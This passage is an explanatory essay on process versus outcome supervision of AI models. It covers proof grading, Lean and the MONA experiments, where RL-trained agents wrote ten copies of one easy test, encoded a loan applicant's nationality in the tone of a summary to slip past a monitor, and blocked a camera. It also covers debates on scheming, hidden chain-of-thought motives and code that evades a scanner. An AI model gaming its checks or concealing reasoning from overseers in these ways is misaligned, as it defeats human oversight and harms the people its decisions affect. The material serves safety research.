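For each of the hardest problems, DeepSeek generated 64 proofs and verified each one 64 times, which made 4,096 verifications before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 verifications. Human experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, and four and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

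All three contests took place before the paper came out, so the problems or their solutions may have been in the training data. A later test avoided most of that risk. MathArena, an evaluation project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, entered models in the 2025 Putnam with the organisers' agreement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the official graders gave 86% to another DeepSeek model using DeepSeekMath-V2's search procedure, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

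These results show that a learned judge of proofs can support very strong performance. They do not measure how much the judge contributed, because DeepSeek published no otherwise identical model trained only on final answers. In a comparison of single attempts, DeepSeek's model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's own verifier did the marking.

Other developers' models have improved as quickly. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98%, GPT-5.4 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro 61% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. MathArena had a jury of language models mark the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. Some automatic graders had also become reliable. GPT-5.4's grades were within a point of the human ones for the three models compared, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 66% for work that people marked at 47%.

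Writing a correct proof and detecting that no proof exists are separate skills. MathArena took results from recent research papers, altered them to be false, and asked models to prove them. A response passed if it identified the statement as false or acknowledged not having a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, while GPT-5.4 passed only 38% despite its near-perfect olympiad score. DeepSeek-v4-Pro passed 14% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5%.

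### Proofs that a program can check

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes the grader's judgement unnecessary. The prover writes a theorem and its proof in formal code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. A developer can use that verdict as a reward without paying experts or training a verifier, and persuasive writing does not affect it. Among systems built on formal proof, Shao and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at IMO 2024 with a great deal of computation, and Seed-Prover, which solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025.

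Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone has to check that the statement matches the problem. Suppose a formal version of the greengrocer's problem is 2 × 2 × 5 − 3 = 17. Lean would accept a proof that replaces 2 × 2 with 2 + 2, because both equal 4. It would not catch the mistake of adding boxes to bags, because the formula doesn't include either. When MathArena built a Lean test from research papers, a human expert checked every formal statement, and the researchers used an extra tool to stop models from altering a statement's meaning by exploiting Lean's syntax.

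Writing formal proofs is also much harder than writing ordinary ones. GPT-5.5 proved only 17% of the 41 statements in that test, the best score of any model, and a single proof could require thousands of lines of code. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the cost of some specialised systems at over $50 per problem. Translating existing solutions is difficult too. Zhou and Zhang had language models translate written solutions into Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, to judge whether the solutions contained errors. The verdicts were right only 2% to 7% of the time, compared with about 90% when language models judged the written solutions directly. With accuracy below 10% on a yes-or-no question, most translations probably failed before Coq could reach a useful verdict.

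An accept-or-reject reward also brings back the problem of credit assignment. A human grader can give a nearly complete proof 6 points out of 7, but Lean rejects a proof with one small error just as it rejects nonsense.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release includes Lean versions of many proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues.

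About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a formal proof with such an error, but a human referee could easily miss it among hundreds of manuscripts. Readers still depend on experts to check the results without a Lean version. In February, OpenAI had noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

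A formal proof in Lean shows that a theorem follows, but not whether it is new, important or properly credited. In August, OpenAI announced ten research results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model had written a Lean proof for each. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

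### Process or outcome supervision?

Grading a finished proof counts as process supervision if one regards the written proof as the process. The expert, the verifier and Lean all check whether each step is valid, whereas rollout labels measure whether a step tends to lead to success. DeepSeek's verifier gives one score for the whole proof, so its feedback is coarser than a label on every step. But a proof gets full marks only if the verifier finds no faulty step, so a proof that reaches the right conclusion through faulty reasoning should not get them.

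DeepSeek's verifier reads only the final response, so the proof is an outcome relative to the model's private reasoning. A model that guessed the key idea or recalled a published solution earns the same reward as one that worked it out. This does little harm in mathematics, because a proof is valid wherever its idea came from. But because the private reasoning is not graded, the success of proof grading supports judging the steps of a finished product and is not evidence about the cost of grading a chain of thought.

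Proofs also change the cost comparison. Where an answer key exists, developers can save money by training without judging the steps, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Without an answer key, a developer who wants a good prover has to pay for the argument itself to be judged. DeepSeek first paid experts for labels, then replaced those labels with computation. It adopted step-by-step judgement because it needed better proofs, the kind of incentive Ought hoped for in tasks without a measurable outcome. But it could train the verifier only because experts can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. In many other fields without an answer key, experts disagree about what a good step is.

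## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An agent that sends messages, edits files or advises a customer changes the situation in which someone will judge its later actions, and it may also influence that person. By contrast, a grader can mark a proof without changing the next problem. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that process and outcome supervision apply to any sequence of actions, and that they discussed reasoning steps only because GSM8K contains no other kind of action. One of their safety arguments concerns agents that can influence the people who rate them.

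### Why influencing the judge earns nothing

Their example is an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly and learns from their total satisfaction. It may learn to shift the users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Suppose it suggests a dinner each day and the user rates each one out of 10. It can suggest a dish the user will enjoy today, or one that nudges the user towards blander food, which is easier to get right tomorrow.

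| Today's suggestion | Rating today | Rating tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dish the user enjoys | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| A nudge towards blander food | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Training on the total rating favours the nudge. If each suggestion earns only its own rating, today's options score 8 and 7, so training favours the better dish. The nudge would still raise tomorrow's rating, but tomorrow's suggestion would get the credit. The assistant can still influence the user, but training no longer rewards it for doing so.

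The argument depends on when the user gives the rating. If the user rated today's dinner a month later, after their tastes had changed, the rating would include the effect of the nudge. The argument also fails if training uses later ratings to reinforce earlier actions, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

A developer could instead look for sequences of actions that amount to tampering and penalise them. Uesato and colleagues point out that this works only for tampering that someone can detect. It is hard to tell whether a system has changed a person's preferences, and many harmless-looking decisions can add up to a large effect. The developer may therefore fix the most noticeable cases and leave the subtler ones. Uesato and colleagues did not test any of this, because solving grade-school problems gave their models no opportunity to influence people.

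### MONA's training objective

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 with MONA, the Google DeepMind method that combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. MONA maximises only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ, instead of the discounted sum of present and later rewards, rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …. The change to the training code is small. The researchers record a whole attempt, split it into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run the usual algorithm.

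Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making an overseer believe that an action will turn out well, and MONA does not prevent this.

To isolate the effect of the objective, the researchers gave both methods the same rewards in each main comparison and varied only how the methods handled later rewards.

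### A coding agent that writes its own tests

In the first environment, the developer has no reliable way to check code and depends on tests that the agent writes. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests. A second copy of Gemini scores whether each test is valid and correct, but isn't told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent then writes the code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

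Some invented numbers, leaving out the length penalty, show why this goes wrong.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total | MONA's reward for the test-writing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found this hack after about 500 training steps. On a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sort also made the code eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

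Over ten training runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the agent's own tests, and MONA scored higher on held-out tests. The MONA agent's code for the sorting problem sorted the list. Both agents tried the hack during training, so lack of exposure to it does not explain MONA's higher score on the held-out tests.

The written scoring rule does not fully explain this result. It gives ten copies of one correct test full marks, so MONA should have no reason to prefer varied tests. Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, about this on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably gave more thorough tests higher scores anyway, and that the agent already tended to write reasonable tests at the start. He considers this a fair stand-in for a human overseer, who would find ten identical tests odd even without knowing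 what they were for. But the team did not run the experiment with a scorer that checked only correctness. MONA's success here therefore depends partly on an overseer who slightly prefers good work. If the overseer had no preference, the outcome would depend on the agent's initial habits.

Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers also had to prompt it to act as a "bad programmer" before training it, to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the agent explored.

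### Loan decisions and a hidden nationality

The second environment tests whether an agent will conceal its reasons. The agent summarises an invented loan application, then sees only that summary when it accepts or rejects the loan. A monitor, also a language model, penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The agent earns +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 if it does not.

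The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the label perfectly, with every Welsh applicant accepted and every English one rejected. Whether income exceeds expenses predicts it only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while one that uses it can reach 1.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored close to 1 with almost no penalty from the monitor. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One application came from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the agent's score, which shows that its decisions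 depended on nationality.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality, and the swap did not change its score. Its summaries were more neutral. Both results held over five training runs.

The monitor had less effect than the set-up suggests. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to pass information covertly, but poor evidence that a monitor's penalties caused the concealment.

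The MONA experiment also provides little evidence on whether approval can teach an agent to plan. The reward for the summary doesn't measure its usefulness, yet the MONA agent's summaries were good enough for its decisions. Lindner suggested to Filan that writing them was easy because an application has only five to ten relevant facts and the agent could repeat them all.

### A camera that an agent can block

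The third environment is a toy one with longer sequences of actions. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole, for a reward of 1. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and an attempt can last up to 50 moves. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole for a reward of 2. If the intended route took 5 moves, it would earn 0.95 in total, and if the hack took 15, it would earn 1.85.

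The researchers set the approval by calculating how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. Moving a box towards the camera delays the intended delivery, so it lowers the approval.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final rates from data released by the MONA researchers. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA produced no hacks and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath, an independent researcher, reran the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best moves from a table, but did not repeat the full training behind these percentages. The percentages are therefore a check of the published data, not a replication.

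Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already used the hack every time. The agent stopped using it in about as many training steps as MONA took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This supports their explanation, since keeping an agent from discovering a hack would not help if it already used one.

### What MONA gave up

MONA did worse on the training reward, most clearly in the loan task, where it earned about 0.4 against nearly 1. A developer watching only that number would conclude that the safer method gave up more than half the reward, even though the extra reward came entirely from discrimination. In the coding task, MONA again did worse on the agent's own tests, but it did better on the hidden ones. Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative therefore depends on the measure, and a developer with a flawed reward may have only the one on which MONA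 does worse. The MONA researchers acknowledge this in their blog post and say that a high-quality evaluation kept out of training could reveal the difference.

None of this measures how much performance MONA loses on a task where the outcome reward is sound. On such a task, a lower reward would mean worse performance, and the size of the loss would depend on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns the best possible play if the overseer's approval of each action equals that action's value under the best possible play. The loss comes from the overseer's foresight falling short of this.

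Experiments in the camera environment added random noise to the approval and varied the horizon, the number of steps ahead whose rewards count in training. Pure MONA has a horizon of one step. Without noise, the one-step agent did as intended, and longer horizons made the hack more likely. With more noise, the one-step agent failed more often, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. But a developer outside a toy environment couldn't see where hacking starts, and would have to guess a safe horizon.

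The approval in that experiment came from a perfect calculation with noise added. A real overseer would often be a trained model, and Heath tried this on a small scale. He trained two simple classifiers to predict the chance of intended behaviour and the chance of hacking, and used the difference between them as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations ran only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The result does show that MONA's reported success depends on an unusually good approval signal.

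How much an overseer's foresight limits a stronger agent is still debated. The MONA researchers use AlphaGo's 37th move as an example of what their method would probably miss. Filan, who follows computer Go, replied that Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, although none of them would have played it. He added that people could often understand AlphaGo's stranger moves by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. He proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner thought that such a program could become significantly superhuman while still missing some exceptional moves.

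Approval also costs money to produce. MONA needs somewhat less computation because it does not pass rewards back through time, but Lindner agreed that the approval probably costs more than this saves. In some experiments MONA learned from less data, because rewarding good first steps led the agent to explore from better positions.

### When approval comes from outcomes

The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with a measured result. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The training was still short-sighted, but the hack came back, and the agent learned to write its summaries in a tone that led the frozen model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

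This procedure uses rollouts to label an action, as *Math-Shepherd* does to label a line of mathematics. The frozen model had no goal of discriminating and no information about the scheme, which relied only on the model's ordinary reaction to tone.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | What it rewards or lets through |
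|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Only actions the overseer could build on, which is very restrictive |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Actions whose value the overseer can see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Hacks that the predictor notices and does not report |
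| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks the overseer might complete without realising |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The same hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second kind. In a prediction market on the loan task, traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning the reason for their forecast.

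In practice, process-based supervision can let the overseer see some results. In the discussion below the blog post, a member of the team recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, but not how the whole task turns out. Seeing immediate results would prevent many simple mistakes and, in the team member's view, should be safe.

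### An overseer who foresees the wrong thing

A forecast can go wrong even when nobody observes the outcome. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this objection to short-sighted training in 2020, and Filan restated it with the example of an AI writing a book. A reader approves the first paragraph because they imagine a finished book they would like. If the imagined book is propaganda the reader would enjoy without recognising it, their approval rewards the first step towards manipulating them.

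Lindner accepted that a scheming policy could still score highest under MONA, but argued that training was much less likely to produce one. The first step of a scheme would have to look better to the overseer than an honest step, and unexplained steps usually look worse.

Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger arises when an overseer correctly predicts that an action will have a good result but misses the bad way it gets there. An overseer who can't foresee the good result of a strange action won't reward it, and one who foresees both the result and the bad method will reject it. Filan's example is an agent that sets up a company that will predictably make a profit, by means the overseer hasn't worked out. Lindner found such cases hard to imagine, apart from prediction markets. But people commonly delegate to companies and programs, and they often know the goal but not the method.

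A commenter on the blog post raised a simpler worry, that training would produce actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One reply used the example of booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu", they can still see what has happened so far and will next approve going back, so the agent wastes some clicks but still books the table. Another reply was that a person's approval of a single step is harder to exploit than their approval of a task that took weeks.

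### The missing realistic test

All of the evidence for MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, comes from environments they designed to make hacking easy to produce and see. They started with more realistic tasks but dropped them because ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns did not yet work well enough on language models. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that realistic demonstrations were the main thing the project had failed to achieve, and that they would be much easier to produce by that time. He also said nobody would build a coding agent the way the team had. A commenter asked for tests on tasks not chosen for their hackability, and the researchers said they would welcome such tests but had moved on to other work.

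Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. Ordinary reinforcement learning was expected to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. They tried this, and sometimes signalled their limits through their opening bids, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training produced no stable hack for MONA to prevent, so the comparison could not show a benefit.

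The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could detect and fix those systems' reward hacking. They proposed it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow, and for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. In one of their examples, an agent earns money by sending malicious code and is penalized whenever a scanner catches it. Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for compressing the code only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

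### Hacks that MONA leaves in place

MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack over several steps, but it does not affect hacks completed in a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a function that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. This happened under both methods, though more often under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers suppressed it with the penalty for long code. MONA also does not prevent a chatbot from flattering a user in a single reply.

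Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to notice and less harmful than multi-step ones, provided that the steps are small. They advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage. Lindner gives the example of letting an agent work for an hour and judging whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. For a very capable agent, a safe step might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short.

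An agent can also reach a longer hack by accident if each step towards it happens to look good to the overseer. A model may have acquired goals of its own, from earlier training or as a side effect of the reinforcement learning, and use a single approved action to commit its later selves to pursuing them. MONA does not reward this, but it does not train the goals away either.

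## Whether grading the reasoning still makes a model safer

The case for process supervision as a safety method that competing developers would adopt has four premises:

1. A safety method protects people only if the leading developers use it.
2. Leading developers use safety methods that cost them little.
3. Process supervision costs them little.
4. Process supervision makes their models safer.

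In 2023 OpenAI hoped that a negative alignment tax in mathematics would lead developers to adopt process supervision, and that hope relied on all four. Since then, evidence on cost has become mixed, and researchers have come to doubt that grading a model's private reasoning makes it safer.

### Who has to adopt it

Adoption matters most for dangers from the most capable systems. If one company trains an agent that learns to tamper with its own measurements, another company's careful training does not protect the people that agent harms.

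However, Ought (2022) thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems, not necessarily all, were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the economy, with small amounts of outcome optimisation. It also expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process supervision for the most important and dangerous uses, provided the method was already good enough to be a realistic option. On this view, research on the method can reduce risk before any leading company wants to use it.

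Ought also suggested that a process-based system could protect itself from being turned into an outcome-based one. For example, if one component proposed adjusting some of the system's parameters to raise an overall score, another could reject the proposal because the system's parts would no longer have roles that make sense independently of that score. Ought acknowledged that this protects only individual systems and assumes a fairly clear line between parts with a clear role and parts without one.

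In a comment on Ought's post, Ivan Vendrov asked why a system's maintainers would install such a check when they would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its outcome. He thought modular systems were more likely to win on price. To control a robotic arm, a developer could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or connect a general vision network to a general action network. The second option could be much cheaper, because many products would share the cost of training the general networks. But a shared network may itself have learned from outcomes, so the steps of a modular system haven't necessarily been supervised.

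### What developers have been willing to pay

Developers sometimes adopt safety measures that slow them down considerably. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". In Kokotajlo's terms, OpenAI gave up some date-competitiveness.

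OpenAI tightened these rules after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident showed that sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) was not enough to contain highly capable models. The burden of stricter rules became acceptable once the danger was visible. But process supervision is supposed to prevent failures that people don't notice, such as the loan agent that conveyed nationality through its tone, and these put no pressure on a company to change its training. The measures OpenAI describes also include isolation, monitoring and a safety review before each new stage, which a developer can add without changing what the training rewards.

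Existing tools are also better suited to outcome-based training. Ought observed in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcome measures than for collecting feedback on processes, and that their researchers tended to prefer outcome-based methods even where these worked worse. DeepSeek-R1 has since described a method for training on outcomes that other developers can follow. Switching to a process-based method would therefore still take extra work, even if it performed as well as outcome supervision.

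### Byrnes's case for a very high tax

Nobody has published a comparison like the mathematics ones for a capable agent on a realistic task, so estimates for such agents rest on argument. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes wrote in 2023 that the tax from process-based supervision might be zero or negative for the AI systems of that time but would be "super high" for systems capable of transforming the economy. He kept that estimate when he updated the essay in January and September 2025.

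Byrnes was assessing Karnofsky's version of the method. The AI thinks without internet access or human contact, then proposes an action, such as sending a particular email. Overseers stop a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out and judge how reasonable they look. Training then uses their judgment to reinforce or discourage only what the AI did since its previous proposal. An AI trained this way has no reason to care whether the project succeeds, except that its overseer cares.

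Byrnes asks the reader to imagine believing, before sending every email, that the world will end as soon as it is sent, and that the boss will then judge only the email. The email's real effects matter only as far as the boss can predict them. Byrnes considers an employee who doesn't care about the company a poor comparison, because even a lazy employee knows that next week's meeting will happen.

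His main example is an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't easily tell. Since the AI is trying only to win approval, the auditor has to be able to distinguish that question from a thousand or a million similar ones that would not advance the design.

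Suppose there are 1,000 plausible emails, only one of which is useful, and the auditor always approves the useful one but also approves 1% of the others by mistake. About ten useless emails would then be approved too, so an AI that selects only for approval has a one-in-eleven chance of sending the useful one. With a million candidates, the chance is about one in 10,000. The auditor can make fewer mistakes by learning more about the project, but Byrnes thinks this would eventually mean redoing much of the work.

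He expects the AI to be especially bad at gathering information. For example, an AI designing a laser sensor might ask to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is unsure, so training rewards the requests that the auditor thinks would resolve the AI's confusion, which may not be the ones that would.

Ought breaks long projects into short tasks that make sense by themselves. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies and ask whether each one was a randomised trial, covered similar people and had an acceptable risk of bias. A person can check each answer without knowing the rest of the review. The bolt question is harder to separate because its value depends on the rest of the design. The tax may therefore be small for work like a literature review and large for work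 like designing the aeroplane.

Byrnes also gives little weight to what a model can already do before this training starts. A language model that has learned from human text will tend to propose sensible emails, so an auditor rarely has to pick one good proposal out of a million. Lindner gave a similar explanation for why the MONA coding agent wrote varied tests when its reward barely required them. Byrnes warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models, because they assume an AI that learns mostly by reinforcement learning while building its own model of the world. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, the good habits a model learns from human text may offer less protection.

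### Where to spend scarce human judgement

Byrnes doubts that people can judge steps well enough, and Vendrov questions whether judging them is the best use of people's time. Vendrov wrote that if he knew which outcome a machine-learning system had been optimised for, and in which environment, he could probably predict its behaviour and failures much better than those of an equally capable system made of thousands of lines of human-written code. Both could fail badly on inputs that an attacker chose, but he thought it would be easier to generate such inputs automatically for the machine-learning system and then guard against them. Limited human supervision might therefore do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better.

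The MONA coding experiment gives Vendrov's argument some support. The agent exploited tests it had written itself, and a developer with thorough tests of its own would have prevented this without approving any steps. But the argument depends on people being able to specify the outcome. Ought's examples include forecasts of the effects of vaccines over decades, where waiting for the result would defeat the purpose. Vendrov's prediction also concerns a particular environment. A system that did well there may behave differently elsewhere, and maintainers who didn't know how it got its results would have little warning.

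The standard reply to doubts about human judgement is that AI tools could improve it. Uesato and colleagues thought process-based methods would need better human understanding to be competitive, and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, makes the same point in its teaching material. In the aeroplane example, an AI assistant could read the project's records and explain to the auditor how the tempering temperature affects the strength of a joint.

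The AI assistant has to be reliable, and the auditor has to be able to check its explanation. Checking an explanation can be easier than producing it, as with DeepSeek's meta-verifier for proofs, but experts on business plans or public policy often disagree about what counts as a fault. Byrnes accepts that thorough audits with AI help would reduce the tax but doubts they would remove it, because some good actions depend on knowledge the AI has and its supervisor lacks.

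*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* also raises the possibility that reinforcement learning becomes more sample-efficient as models grow, so that larger models learn as much from fewer labelled examples. The best strategy could then be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. With a budget of $1 million, a developer who needs a million labels can spend $1 on each, while one who needs only a thousand can spend $1,000 on each, enough for an expert to study a proposal for several hours. No one has established how this trade-off changes with scale. If scale does favour expensive labels, they would help both with Byrnes's aeroplane and with specifying outcomes, so this wouldn't settle his disagreement with Ought or Vendrov's.

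### From approved reasoning to hidden motives

Process supervision could be cheap and still fail to make models safer. In 2023 OpenAI argued that rewarding each correct step directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. It also expected the reasoning to be easier to interpret because the model would be following a process people had approved, whereas outcome supervision might reward a bad process that was harder to examine.

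Researchers have since found that grading a model's private reasoning can teach the model to hide its motives. If the reasoning then passes inspection, the model may have had no bad motive, or it may have learned to leave the motive out.

OpenAI now tests its models during training for monitorability, which its 2026 post defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In the post's example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. A grader who penalised the statement would therefore penalise the more monitorable model.

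The finding is not evidence against grading a finished product such as a proof, so the claim that process supervision makes models safer is much weaker for private reasoning than for written work.

### What developers do with the chain of thought

DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness grader read only the final summary, but its harmlessness grader read the whole response, including the reasoning. R1's users can read its reasoning, so dangerous instructions there could do as much harm as in the answer. But grading the reasoning trains it to look harmless, which makes it less useful as evidence of what the model would do. A developer who hides the reasoning from users has less need to grade it.

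Developers who try to keep graders away from a model's reasoning can still expose it by accident, as Anthropic has. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists three such incidents ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). In the most recent one, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication had led to exposure in Opus 4.

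Anthropic described these exposures as accidents, which implies that it meant to keep the reasoning out of the reward. Redwood Research argues that the earlier Opus 4.6 error should have led Anthropic to rework its development process so that this could not happen again. A company's stated intention is therefore weak evidence to outsiders about how it trained a particular model.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposal is based on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. The documentation could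 usefully record which graders had access to the chain of thought and how the developer checked this.

### Approving proposals and leaving the thinking alone

Karnofsky's version of process supervision does not require anyone to grade private reasoning. In Byrnes's account, an AI could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow, and the method would still count as process-based, because overseers judge only the email it then proposes to send. The defining rule is that training signals never pass through real-world consequences. MONA has the same structure. Both approaches let developers monitor the chain of thought without rewarding it.

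Byrnes was initially sceptical of calling the method process-based. He found the label "almost a shell game" because each proposal is itself the outcome of hidden thinking. An AI could use its thinking time to plan an escape and then print a message meant to manipulate whoever reads it. He called the idea that the printed steps describe everything important a hope rather than a plan.

He nevertheless concluded that the method solves a narrower problem. Without it, an AI might take small, unnoticed actions that gain it money or influence. If these help with its task, training reinforces them, and the AI gradually becomes bolder and better at concealing them. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the benefits of such actions never affect the training signal. The AI still learns to make its proposals look better than they are, and might mislead auditors about things they can't check. Karnofsky argues that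 this kind of deception doesn't lead to an AI takeover, and Byrnes was inclined to agree.

Karnofsky and Byrnes disagree about the risk that an AI behaves well throughout training and then acts on goals of its own. In a comment that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely under process supervision than harm from an AI that training has rewarded for pursuing unintended outcomes. Byrnes considers it a massive, unsolved problem. Planning, inventing strategies and predicting how the auditor will react all help an AI write proposals that pass an audit, and it would need the same skills to carry out a harmful plan.

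Training may even encourage long-term goals, although it rewards only the next proposal. Auditors approve proposals partly because they expect good consequences, so an AI with goals for the future will often make proposals that score well. While its goals agree with the auditors' judgements, training strengthens both those goals and its tendency to propose what auditors approve. The two might conflict only in an unfamiliar situation, where a capable AI could do serious damage before any correction reached it.

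Byrnes would therefore rather work on a model's motivations directly, using tools that examine or alter what happens inside it, and he doesn't think process supervision makes this easier. Karnofsky gives significant weight to the possibility that such tools won't work and that the feared goals won't arise either, in which case avoiding rewards for unintended outcomes would matter a great deal. He also suggested to Byrnes that process supervision might be less likely than outcome supervision to instil a misleading substitute for the intended goal. Byrnes allowed that this could be true, but said he would take it to mean that outcome supervision is even worse, not that process supervision is good.
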